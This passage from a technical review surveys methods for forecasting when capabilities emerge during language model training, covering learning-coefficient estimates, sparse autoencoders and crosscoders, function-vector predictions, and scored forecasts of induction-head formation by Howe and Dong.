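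That suggests the estimates reflect something real in large models. However, both quantities rose during training, and two rising curves will correlate to some extent even if they are otherwise unrelated. The study also did not test whether the coefficient changes at capability transitions. Urdshals and colleagues list sensitivity to settings and a likely gap between estimated and true values as the main limitations.

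The largest application that Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) cite in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* is to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during post-training. Hoogland and colleagues needed about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor to cover all the checkpoints of their 3-million-parameter model. With fewer chains, later runs took about 2 hours each on Google's TPU processors. They found that the computation required grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. At that rate, the version with fewer chains would take about 4,600 TPU hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model with the same number of checkpoints and the same amount of text.

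Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem when they studied Pythia-1B at 154 checkpoints on a task with nested brackets, where the model must close the most recently opened bracket. They first identified a circuit of 26 components using ablations and other interventions. When they then ran the standard sampler, it moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When the pull towards w* was strong enough to prevent this, the result depended on that pull instead of the loss. The estimate may therefore describe a different region of the landscape from the one around the trained model.

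They instead kept the samples within a region where the predictions hardly changed. In that region, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. Higher-order effects, such as those that distinguish w⁴ from w², contributed only about 0.03% of the estimate at one typical setting. The estimate was therefore close to a count of the directions in which the loss curves noticeably, and this count kept growing as they raised the inverse temperature, with no natural stopping point.

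This weakens the argument that the coefficient captures information that curvature does not. Hoogland and colleagues had found that two standard curvature measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries in the regression model. The two results are compatible because those measures mostly reflect the steepest directions, not the number of curved directions. But anyone who uses the coefficient on a large model would now have to compare it with a count of curved directions, which doesn't require singular learning theory.

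Ji and colleagues also tested whether geometry follows the growth of a known circuit. For each component, they compared changes in total curvature with changes in importance, meaning how much the model depended on that component. The typical correlation was 0.51 after they controlled for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. It was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's importance with the median across all components, so most of the relationship came from a trend shared by the whole model. The number of curved directions was more specific to each component, but its correlation with importance was only 0.09 for the circuit's components, compared with 0.47 for the others. They attribute this to circuit components becoming more important by having a stronger effect along directions that are already curved.

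These correlations compare changes over the same interval, so they do not measure lead time. The experiment also did not include an abrupt transition, because Pythia-1B learned the bracket task gradually and reached only about 60% accuracy.

### From a change in geometry to a capability

Barez and colleagues judge the evidence for the coefficient to be largely retrospective. Once training was over, researchers matched changes in its curve to events they already knew about, but nobody has yet shown that the coefficient can predict a transition.

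Even a reliable change in the coefficient would not identify the capability. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ and a loss of w₁⁴ + w₂² both have a coefficient of 3/4, although the two weights have swapped roles. In a language model, one circuit could form while another simplified, leaving the coefficient unchanged. The coefficient also depends on the total loss, to which a rare skill contributes very little. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large-scale changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to stand out in the curve.

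Measuring the coefficient on data that require a particular skill would narrow the possibilities, but the researcher would have to choose the skill in advance, which gives up part of the advantage of an unsupervised measure. The result would also describe how the current weights handle those data, and a model that lacks the skill may have no structure for it yet.

Hoogland and colleagues used scores designed for the task, such as attention to the previous token, to identify what happened in each stage. The coefficient's curve alone would have been ambiguous, because the coefficient fell just before in-context learning emerged in the language model, but also while the regression model was becoming less reliable on unusual inputs.

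## Tracking features and representations across checkpoints

Features can give researchers some idea of what a model has learned, which a change in the local learning coefficient cannot. A feature is a pattern in the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) that corresponds to a recognisable concept. If the features a capability needs form before the capability does, they could indicate both that a transition is coming and what kind of ability to expect.

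### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers usually treat a feature as a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds such directions by rebuilding each list of activations x from a few entries in a learned dictionary:

z = top-k(E·x)
x̂ = D·z

The matrix E calculates a strength for every feature in the dictionary. The top-k step keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂. A researcher can then collect the texts that activate a feature most strongly and work out what they have in common.

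A dictionary learned at one checkpoint may not fit the next. If further training rotates a feature's direction by 60°, the old dictionary entry detects it at only half strength, because cos 60° = 0.5. After a rotation of 90° the entry detects nothing, although the model may use the concept exactly as before. Training a new autoencoder at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but then nothing links feature 38 in one dictionary to feature 38 in the next. Barez and colleagues list instability across seeds as a known problem of sparse autoencoders, so two dictionaries can differ even when the model has not changed.

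A crosscoder deals with this by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints at once. It takes the activations x₁, …, x_T that T checkpoints produce for the same token and rebuilds all of them from a single list of strengths:

z = f(E₁·x₁ + … + E_T·x_T)
x̂_t = D_t·z for each checkpoint t

The function f again leaves only a few strengths above zero. Each feature has one strength for a given token but a separate direction at each checkpoint, so researchers can recognise the feature even after its direction rotates. The direction's length at each checkpoint indicates how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. If the length is near 0 at the first three checkpoints and 0.8 at the fourth, the feature formed between the third and the fourth.

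During a training run, researchers could train a crosscoder on the checkpoints saved so far. It would contain only features that at least one of those checkpoints already had, and researchers would have to update it as training continued.

### When features appear

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, applied a single sparse autoencoder to 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They gave the model 26,074 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and a harder version of it, and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. They trained the autoencoder, which had 512 features, on the final checkpoint, then counted how many of its labelled features the same questions activated at earlier checkpoints.

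| Training steps | Share of features active |
|---|---|
| First 1,000 | Below 3% |
| By 5,000 | First rise, of 19.4 percentage points |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | Up 17.5 points |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | Down 31.8 points |
| 30,000 to 40,000 | Up 55.9 points |
| 143,000 (end) | Above 99% |

Some features related to physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy were active from the first steps. No features for history, biology, chemistry or business were active until about step 10,000. The number of active features in these subjects then rose steeply, and nearly all were active by a point between steps 30,000 and 60,000.

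These dates are hard to interpret because the dictionary comes from the end of the run. An inactive feature could be absent or present in a different direction. The second possibility might explain the fall after step 20,000, as Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the model may have been reorganising its representations. They also set k to 1, so each question could activate only one feature. A low share early in training could simply mean that most questions activated the same few features.

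The labels are also approximate. A language model wrote each one after seeing ten texts that activated the feature, and the researchers kept the label if it distinguished five more activating texts from five others with at most one error. They then matched labels to subjects by how similar their wording was. "Comparative Analysis" became one of the top three features for history, and "Real-world Mathematical Applications" counted for both physics and mathematics.

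The change was even more abrupt across model sizes. After rotating each smaller model's activations to match those of Pythia-12B as closely as possible, Sawmya and colleagues found fewer than 5% of the features active at 160 million parameters and about 95% at 410 million. They take this as a sign that the concepts require a minimum capacity. The result is discouraging for forecasting because the smaller models showed no steady rise to extrapolate. The study also relates features to training time and model size but not to accuracy, so it doesn't establish whether the features form before the corresponding ability.

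### Predicting learning curves from function vectors

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) connects internal representations to measured abilities. It compares whole tasks, whereas earlier work it cites by Ge and colleagues followed features through pretraining using sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods behind autoencoders and crosscoders.

One study tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from four families, using about 20 checkpoints each, on 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. One simple task might be to turn "run" into "running", and another to put a word in capitals. A composite task would combine the two, so the answer for "run" would be "RUNNING".

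Different models reached 80% accuracy on these tasks in a similar order. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order. In 54 of 76 cases a composite task emerged no earlier than its components, but in 19 it came before one of them and in three before both. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues instead defined emergence as the point at which a model reached half or 80% of its own best score. All the tasks use exact-match scoring, so a sudden rise in accuracy could hide gradual progress.

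To predict the learning curve of a composite task, they first represented each task by a function vector. They gave a model prompts with worked examples, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and recorded its activations at the last token of each, where it begins its answer. The function vector is the average of these activations at one layer. For one of the nine models, they instead used the output of the attention heads with the strongest causal effect on the task.

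They then predicted the held-out task's accuracy from the accuracies of tasks with similar vectors. The similarity between tasks i and j is

K(i, j) = exp(−‖v_i − v_j‖² / 2σ²)

where v_i and v_j are their function vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The prediction for training step t is

â(t) = k · (K + λI)⁻¹ · y_t

Here y_t lists the accuracies on the other tasks at step t, and k lists those tasks' similarities to the held-out task. K contains the similarities among the other tasks, which keeps several near-identical tasks from counting too heavily. The small constant λ limits overfitting.

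Suppose there are only two other tasks, which hardly resemble each other. If the held-out task has a similarity of 0.8 to the first and 0.1 to the second, its predicted accuracy is about 0.8 times the first task's accuracy plus 0.1 times the second's. The prediction is 0.50 when those accuracies are 0.6 and 0.2, and rises to 0.79 when they reach 0.9 and 0.7.

Over 26 held-out tasks, the average R² ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model. This R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high even when the predicted level is wrong. For example, a prediction that was always half the true accuracy would score 1. The average absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.07 to 0.20. When Liu and colleagues predicted from simple tasks alone, the R² for their 13-billion-parameter model rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.86, but the error more than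 doubled, from 0.10 to 0.24.

The method does not forecast a skill before it appears, for two reasons. It computes the function vector only from correct answers, so the model must already succeed at the task at least occasionally. Its prediction for step t also uses the other tasks' accuracies at that step. Each task has one vector for its whole accuracy curve, but Liu and colleagues don't specify which checkpoint the vectors come from.

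Taking the vectors from an older, finished model would remove the first obstacle. Removing the second would require forecasting accuracy on the other tasks. The study also cannot provide a false-alarm rate, because the researchers discarded tasks whose accuracy hardly changed. Most of these tasks involved reversing a word, which the models usually failed to do throughout training.

### Delayed generalisation in pretraining

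Language models see most of their training text only about once, so it's not obvious that they should show the delayed generalisation seen in grokking. If they do, internal changes during the delay might predict the improvement.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for such changes in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. For each text, the researchers listed the experts that did most of the work in each layer. They call this list the text's pathway, and they measured two properties of it:

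- Pathway distance is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one text's pathway into another's. The pathways 3-5-2-7 and 3-5-4-7 are one substitution apart.
- Pathway consistency measures how similar the router's choices are in neighbouring layers for a single text.

Early in training, most texts took nearly the same route, so the distance between routes was low. It rose as the model memorised individual texts and fell again afterwards, although the loss on those texts had levelled off. Routes also became smoother from layer to layer. Li and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards computation that related texts share. A single low reading is therefore ambiguous, because it can occur before memorisation or long after it.

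In tests of mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, pathway distance had a correlation with accuracy of between −0.93 and −0.98, and consistency had one of between 0.92 and 0.99. Training loss tracked accuracy much less closely. But the analysis included only checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, so it can't show whether either measure gives early warning. The correlations also rest on very little data. A rank correlation can take only certain values for a given number of points, and the reported values match four to six checkpoints per subject. With so few checkpoints, almost any two steady trends would correlate strongly.

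The evidence for the delay itself has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues grouped test questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly for the rest of training. By that definition, the model got every question in a group wrong at the preceding checkpoint, so the group's accuracy jumps automatically. They also counted a training text as memorised only if its loss stayed close to its final value, which isn't known until the run ends.

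Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, also object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so it is unclear whether the delay comes from pretraining alone. Muckatira and colleagues avoided this problem by testing grammar directly, using pairs of sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". They counted a model as correct if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

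Muckatira and colleagues divided the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase from either sentence, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", had appeared word for word in the training text. In three runs of a 60-million-parameter model, accuracy reached 80% on pairs with seen phrases 100 to 900 steps earlier than on the other pairs, depending on the grammatical rule and the seed. To check whether this lag depended on how they had divided the pairs, they repeated the calculation with 1,000 random divisions of the same sizes. For five of the six rules tested, the lag was longer than chance would explain in at least two seeds. Models with 35 million and 130 million parameters generally showed a lag too.

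This is better evidence of delayed generalisation than the pathway study provides, although the lag is short and a model may have learned the rule from other phrases. Improvement on familiar phrases came first, which suggests an early sign that doesn't require looking inside the model. The researchers also subtracted the activations for the ungrammatical sentence in each pair from those for the grammatical one, and counted how many independent directions these differences occupied. This count was less useful as a warning because it fluctuated during the delay and rose clearly only after the model had generalised.

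### A phase diagram from layer to layer

A measure of the whole representation avoids having to match individual features. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, describe the activations for a document at each layer by two numbers:

u = |δ|² / √tr(C²)
d = (tr C)² / tr(C²)

Here δ is the difference between the document's average activation and the average for other documents. C is the covariance matrix of its tokens' activations, which describes how they vary around the document's average, and tr adds up a matrix's diagonal entries. A high u means the document is easy to distinguish from others. The second number, d, is the effective number of directions in which the activations vary. For example, d is 10 if they vary equally in ten directions, and 16/10 = 1.6 if they vary in two directions with variances of 3 and 1.

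Plotting u against d for each layer gives a path through the model. In eight trained models with about 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the paths all ended in the same small region, near u = 1.08 and d = 117. Song and colleagues call the area around it the working phase. When they replaced the trained weights inside the layers with random ones, the paths of most of the 156 resulting networks drifted elsewhere.

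They describe each step along a path with an equation borrowed from the physics of moving particles:

next step = α × previous step + F(position) + noise

The coefficient α measures how strongly a path tends to continue in its previous direction, and F is the average push at its current position. α was about 0.29 for the random networks and about zero for the trained models.

The researchers then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of later-layer positions in the working phase jumped from almost none to a large majority, and α fell to nearly zero. This is close to an order parameter in physics, with training time as the control parameter. Both measures are needed because the network at step 0 already fell in the working-phase region by position, even though its α was that of an untrained network.

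The jump comes from a single run, and Pythia has no public checkpoint between those two steps, so the change could have taken anywhere from a few steps to 256. Song and colleagues compare it with grokking and the formation of induction heads, but they don't show that it leads to either. The jump is also complete by step 512, only 0.4% of the way through Pythia's training. In Pythia-12B, almost none of the features that Sawmya and colleagues tracked were active until after step 1,000. The phase diagram may therefore distinguish models that have barely begun to learn from those further along, but not models that have a particular later capability from those that lack it.

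### Testing whether a model uses a concept

All these measures can detect structure that has no effect on what the model does. Researchers often test for a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is plural. A probe might succeed even on a network with random weights, because the activations still depend on the input word. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the network may not use it.

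Muckatira and colleagues tested whether a single direction in the activations separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For irregular past participles, it did so early in training, well before the model reached 80% on unfamiliar phrases. But for one form of subject-verb agreement, the separation stayed closer to chance even though the model passed 80% in two of three seeds. This measure would therefore have given an early sign of the first ability but could have missed the second.

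Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, use a stricter test. At each layer and checkpoint, they break the activations down into concepts and choose a small set with a mask that can keep each concept fully, partly or not at all. They rebuild the activations from what remains and put them back into the model. The chosen concepts count as sufficient only if the rebuilt activations preserve a specified target, such as the model's output.

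In seven models, substantially less had to be kept to preserve the later computation than to reconstruct the activations, and keeping only that much changed the models' predictions only slightly. Much of what a sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct may therefore matter little to the output, so a count of new features could rise sharply without a corresponding change in ability.

To test whether a concept is necessary as well as sufficient, a researcher would remove it and check whether performance falls. The strongest head in the induction circuit that Singh and colleagues studied was sufficient but not necessary, because the other heads could do the same job.

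Both tests are hard to use for early warning because they need a behaviour to preserve or damage. A previous-token head that forms before its induction head is the kind of precursor a forecaster wants to find, but it might fail both tests because removing it at that stage could change almost nothing. Bernas and colleagues also measure how well concepts from an earlier checkpoint can reconstruct the activations of the final one. This could identify structures that become useful later, but only after the run has finished. To show during a run that an unused structure will matter, researchers would need evidence from earlier runs in which they blocked or delayed that structure and observed the effect on the capability.

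## Issuing a forecast and scoring it

To turn an early internal sign into a forecast, researchers must commit to a date and a margin of error. The method must also produce no forecast in runs where the capability never appears.

Barez and colleagues conclude that hardly anyone has issued and scored forecasts of capability transitions. Because the evidence is nearly all retrospective, they do not consider early-warning signals reliable until someone has used them to predict outcomes in advance. Researchers have posed the forecasting problem most explicitly for memorisation. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues tried to predict whether a model would memorise a particular training text, using smaller models and early checkpoints of the same run. They argued that a missed case is a worse error than a false alarm, because after a miss the developer trains a full model that leaks the text, while a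 false alarm wastes only a trial run that uses little compute.

Two preprints from July 2026 attempt real forecasts of a capability transition, the arrival of induction. They are *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Gunner Levi Howe) and *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong). Each has a single author, uses small models and tests its forecasts mainly on this capability. No independent replication or published critique of either seems to exist yet.

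### Rules for scoring

Howe sets out a scoring protocol:

- The event is the first time a behavioural score passes a fixed value. Howe originally used half of each run's own maximum, but one late outlier could raise the maximum and so move the date.
- The forecaster sees only the measurements logged so far and may raise one alarm per run. An alarm after the event earns no lead time, and a run that gains the capability without an alarm counts as a miss.
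- The forecast includes an interval of dates, and the score records how often the event falls inside it.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the capability in which the alarm goes off. It may not exceed 5%.
- The forecaster fixes every threshold and constant before the test runs exist, then scores those runs once.

The false-alarm rate depends on which runs count as lacking the capability. If a run ended too soon for the capability to form, an alarm in it may have been right. Howe therefore builds blocked runs, in which the capability cannot form no matter how long training lasts.

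Establishing a low false-alarm rate takes many blocked runs. Howe requires at least five in every set used to fit or test a rule, after an earlier fit with only one gave a meaningless result. With five, the 5% cap allows no alarms, but a rule with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still pass about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a forecaster would need 59 blocked runs without an alarm.

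Few proposed warning signals come with this information. *Feature Lottery?* (2026), for example, describes an internal signal in an image model that responded to a change in training about eight epochs before the model's accuracy did. According to the paper, this lead depends on thresholds chosen afterwards and on one seed per condition. The signal also changed early in a run whose accuracy went on to improve, so it did not show whether the model would get better or worse.

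### Thirty runs of one recipe

Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language in which each token's probabilities depend on the token before it and some passages repeat. Thirty had two layers and differed only in random seed. Ten blocked runs used the same language without repetition, so induction would not have helped. Another five had only one layer, so they could not build the usual induction circuit.

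The event occurred when a model's advantage on repeated text reached 2 nats at two consecutive tests. At 2 nats, the model gives the correct token about seven times as much probability when it can copy that token as when it can't. The alarm went off when the strongest previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10.

All 30 models learned induction, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (95% confidence interval 0.911 to 0.995). The median lead was 975 steps, about 15% of the time to the event. These results are a counterexample, for one capability in small models, to the view in *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* that nobody can predict when a capability will appear within a run.

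An alarm based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well, also with a rank correlation of 0.977, though Howe chose the most favourable loss threshold after seeing the results. Its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came 25 steps too late, so it was mostly detecting the transition as it happened.

Howe had planned to compare the rules by rank correlation alone, and they would have tied on that measure. But a rule that flagged each event only as it occurred would rank the runs perfectly and give no warning, so the protocol now requires every forecaster to report both rank correlation and lead time.

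Howe forecast that the event would occur 975 steps after the alarm and used split-conformal calibration to set the margin of error. This method measures the forecast's errors on one group of runs and sets the margin wide enough to cover a given share of them, here 90%. With 15 calibration runs, the standard version uses the largest error as the margin. The interval, 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, contained the event in all 15 of the remaining runs. Howe acknowledges that this first calibration was not blind.

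The blocked runs set off no alarms, but they were an easy test because the scores of their previous-token heads never rose above 0.061. Howe had expected these heads to form even without repetition, but they have no use in a language where the current token already determines the probabilities of the next one.

### Comparison with a constant guess

The latest of the 30 event times is only 1.31 times the earliest, just above the minimum ratio of 1.3 that Howe set in advance for a useful test. A forecaster who knew this range could guess its midpoint, step 6,525, for every new run of the same recipe without looking inside the model. If new runs behave like the old ones, a 31st event would fall within the range about 94% of the time.

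The table compares this guess with two forecasts for a run whose alarm goes off at step 5,000. One uses the fixed offset, and the other uses Howe's final rule, which multiplies the date of the alarm.

| Forecast | When available | Central date | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Before training | 6,525 | 5,650–7,400 | 1,750 |
| Alarm plus 975 steps | Step 5,000 | 5,975 | 5,825–6,125 | 300 |
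| Alarm times 1.19 | Step 5,000 | 5,950 | 5,550–6,800 | 1,250 |

For a familiar recipe, the fixed offset narrows the interval to about a sixth of its original width. Looking inside the model therefore makes the forecast more precise, but the constant guess is available thousands of steps earlier. The final rule, which is meant for recipes whose usual transition date is unknown, narrows the interval by less than a third.

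### Blind tests on new recipes

Howe tested the frozen rules on three new recipes. The two versions of the rule performed as follows:

| What changed | Rule | Events inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider model and less repetition | Alarm plus 825 to 1,125 steps | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New table of token probabilities | Alarm plus 825 to 1,125 steps | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| New learning rate | Alarm times 1.11 to 1.36 | 5 of 5 | None |

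The median leads in the first two tests were about 1,012 and 988 steps, close to the original 975. The second test, which Howe calls a change of language, kept the language's structure but changed its probabilities. Howe found that neither test's change had much effect on how long induction took to emerge. A constant guess based on the first 30 runs might therefore have covered many of these events.

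Changes in optimisation had a larger effect. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and event 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed offset would have failed in these runs. But when Howe pooled 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the time to the event, with a median of 0.843 and a range of 0.739 to 0.898. The multiplier 1.19 is the reciprocal of the median, and the reciprocals of the ends of the range are approximately 1.11 and 1.36.

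Howe found this ratio after seeing the data, so the third test was needed to check it. The observed multipliers were between 1.160 and 1.226, well inside the interval. Five successes are still weak evidence about how often the interval will hold. An interval that covered only 70% of events would contain all five about one time in six, and would contain ten out of ten 3% of the time.

Howe froze each rule in a public code repository before creating the test data. This makes it harder to adjust a rule afterwards, though no outside body registered the plans.

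### A language that causes false alarms

A previous-token head can be useful for something other than induction. Howe built a language in which the probabilities of the next token depend on the previous token as well as the current one, so such a head improves a model's predictions even if the model never learns to copy. The original alarm went off in all ten blocked runs in this language, between steps 650 and 4,400.

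Howe had prepared a stricter alarm in advance, which required both a sufficiently high previous-token score and an early improvement in copying at the same test. It never went off in the ten blocked runs. In the ten runs that learned induction, the alarms went off in the same order as the runs learned it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The improvement in copying was not reliable enough alone, because it gave temporary false alarms in two runs.

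The repair makes it less clear whether the warning comes from the internal score or from behaviour. If previous-token heads also formed early in the runs that learned induction, the combined alarm usually went off only once copying began to improve. Its timing would then depend mostly on behaviour, while the internal score filtered out false alarms. In the first 30 runs, by contrast, early copying was almost uncorrelated with the date (rank correlation −0.03).

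Across all experiments, Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when the alarm suits the language. Even if these runs were a single uniform sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Howe calls the rate certified, but 33 runs are too few to show that it meets the protocol's own 5% cap.

### Failures on grokking

Before turning to language models, Howe tried the protocol on 466 grokking runs from earlier experiments. Some runs trained transformers on modular arithmetic, and others trained simpler networks to recognise handwritten digits. Changes to the training in those experiments had moved generalisation earlier or later by a factor of up to about 100.

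Forecasting worked well when the test runs resembled the runs used for fitting. On the digits, a forecaster combining several measures gave a median lead of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before generalisation, without false alarms on structurally blocked runs. But when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with altered training, the median lead fell to zero. The forecaster used the weight norm to suppress false alarms, and the alterations broke the link between the norm and generalisation.

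A simpler measure of what the network had learned kept a lead of 4,400 to 16,400 steps under the same alterations, but it was prone to false alarms on other data. Howe got a better result by combining it with limits on the weight norm from earlier work on the mechanism. The combination worked because Howe already knew something about why these networks generalise, and it kept a median lead of 12,400 steps and missed no events.

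In modular arithmetic, no forecaster met the 5% cap. Some blocked networks showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did just before generalising. Thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or digits also failed on the other.

A measure that required no labelled answers looked like the best forecaster in validation, with a lead of 34,200 steps, but it raised false alarms on new blocked runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the altered training rather than the approach of generalisation.

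### Public checkpoints

Howe also checked whether previous-token heads form before induction heads in models trained by others. In five Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters, the strongest previous-token score had reached 0.37 by 1.07 billion training tokens, while the induction score was 0.019. At the next public checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens, the induction score was 0.93. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) separately measured two of the same model sizes and found the same previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512, rising to 0.95 at step 1,000.

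The order was the same in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In the first, the previous-token score was 0.43 at 8 billion tokens, when copying was still below the 2-nat criterion, which it passed by 12 billion. In OLMo-2, the score was 0.22 at 1 billion tokens, when the model could not yet copy, and the first recorded success was at 21 billion. These checkpoints are too far apart to test a multiplier of 1.19, though they do show that the precursor came first.

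They also cannot show whether the alarm distinguishes early runs from late ones. All five Pythia models had the same batch size and context length, and all learned induction between the same two checkpoints, so predicting the same transition point for every model would have worked.

Following a particular head would be risky even in these models. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the induction heads present when the circuit formed with those present at the end of training, in three models with about a billion active parameters. Only about a third of the heads in the two groups combined were in both. Howe's score avoids this problem by using the strongest head at each checkpoint.

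### A rate equation for new circuits

Howe offers no tested explanation for why the alarm comes at about 84% of the time to the event. Dong tries to derive such a ratio from a theory of how circuits form. The theory borrows from nucleation, the process by which a crystal starts to grow once enough molecules happen to line up. Its rate equation is

J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

J is the rate at which a circuit forms, so a higher J means a shorter wait. The other terms are:

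- N, the number of places where the circuit could form, such as attention heads that have no fixed role yet
- ν, how often training makes an attempt
- σ(c), the push from the data, which depends on the share c of training text that rewards the circuit
- K, the number of parts that must come together, and β, the cost of each part
- D, the rate at which the circuit breaks up again

The data term has a threshold. When Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on text mixed with repeated passages, none of the 12 runs with up to 26% repetition learned induction, but four of the five runs with 28% did.

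The exponential term assumes that a partly complete set of parts earns no reward. If each missing part has a one-in-ten chance of being right in a given attempt, three missing parts will all be right once in 1,000 attempts, however many parts the network already has. Dong therefore expects the wait to depend on the number of missing parts, not on the size of the whole circuit.

To test this, Dong used a task much like sparse parity, where knowing only some of the K relevant bits is no help. Dong first trained networks on versions with fewer relevant bits, to give them some of the parts, and then measured how long they took to learn the full version. Networks missing three parts needed a median of 4,550, 6,225 and 5,412 steps when the full circuit had three, four and five parts, respectively. These medians show no steady growth with circuit size, but the uncertainty is large, as all three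 confidence intervals include the range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. For networks that started with none of the parts, learning time grew about thirteenfold over the range of circuit sizes.

Dong also removed parts of circuits in Pythia models. In 32 cases where at least two parts were individually necessary, removing one left a median of 17% of the capability, while removing a random head left 100%. The finished circuits therefore need several parts at once, but those parts didn't necessarily form in a single attempt, because parts that grow gradually can also become useful only together.

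### The precursor clock

If a circuit and its precursor have the same N and ν, the theory gives the ratio of their average arrival times as

C = e^(β(K − 1))

For induction, Dong takes K = 2, for the previous-token head and the induction head. Five Pythia models gave C = 1.241, which makes β about 0.22. Dong then used this value of C, unchanged, to make forecasts for six other models. All six forecasts were within the 25% margin set in advance, and the median error was 5%. For OLMo-1B, the measured ratio was 1.244.

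Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed, and the sixth was Pythia-1B. Howe found that standard and deduplicated models learned induction between the same two checkpoints, so these tests are not very independent. Predicting the same date for every test model, based on the first five models, might have done about as well.

The public checkpoints create another difficulty. Dong dates each event to the point where its score reaches 0.5 and interpolates between checkpoints to find it. For Pythia, both events usually fall in the gap between steps 512 and 1,000, where no public checkpoint exists. Using the scores from Howe and *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, interpolation on a logarithmic scale gives:

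| Score | Step 512 | Step 1,000 | Estimated step at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head | 0.37 | 0.95 | 595 |
| Induction head | 0.019 | 0.93 | 729 |

The ratio of these dates is 1.23, almost the same as Dong's constant. Any model with similar scores at the two checkpoints would give a similar ratio, whatever happened between them. The 5% error therefore measures agreement with an estimated date, not with an observed transition.

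If the estimates are right, the clock gives little warning. A previous-token date of step 595 gives a forecast of step 738, about 140 steps later, which is 0.1% of Pythia's training. Dong also tried a version that uses a single attention score from step 512, before induction is visible. This version is closer to a usable forecast and had a median error of 12.8%. Howe's multiplier of 1.19 is close to Dong's 1.241, but they measure different intervals because Howe's starts from a previous-token score of 0.10 instead of 0.5.

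The clock's false-alarm rate also can't be estimated, because every test model learned induction. Dong's other experiments suggest where false alarms could arise. A 70-million-parameter model trained on plain text for 3,600 steps did not learn induction in the 4,400 steps after the repeated passages were added. Before they were added, its previous-token head had kept growing and its validation loss had kept falling. Dong traced the failure to attention patterns that had become too fixed. Resetting the weights that determine where heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in all six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what they copy did so in none.

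A model can learn induction without gaining a later capability. Dong found that Pythia models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learned to infer labels from examples in the prompt after about 3,900 steps, roughly five times as many as induction took. The 70-million-parameter model had induction heads but never learned to infer labels this way, so a forecast based on those heads would have been a false alarm.

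### Does the timing support the theory?

A stable ratio between two dates could be useful even if the nucleation theory were wrong. Under the theory, the wait for a circuit is memoryless, which is a stronger claim than a stable ratio. If that is right, a circuit is no more likely to form in the next 100 steps after a long wait than after a short one, and waiting times vary widely from run to run.

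In Howe's first 30 runs, induction followed the previous-token alarm by 825 to 1,125 steps. If the wait were memoryless with an average of 975 steps, only about 11% of waits would fall in that range. Such regular waits suggest steady growth toward a threshold rather than a rare event that could happen at any moment.

Dong observed nearly memoryless waits in small artificial tasks, but only when circuits were very hard to form. When they were easier to form, the wait was almost the same in every run. Induction in language models may be one of the easier cases. At Dong's estimate of β ≈ 0.23, each extra part multiplies the wait by only about 1.26, compared with at least 11 in the parity task. Dong accepts that real circuits do not form by blind search and proposes that most parts form gradually, leaving one difficult final step.

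Dong attributes the regularity to a common pace across the stages of a run, which cancels out when one date is divided by another. In models trained from scratch, the lengths of successive stages had a correlation of 0.89. This helps explain why a ratio of dates could predict when a transition will occur. But it is consistent with any process in which some runs are faster than others, so it doesn't specifically support a memoryless one.

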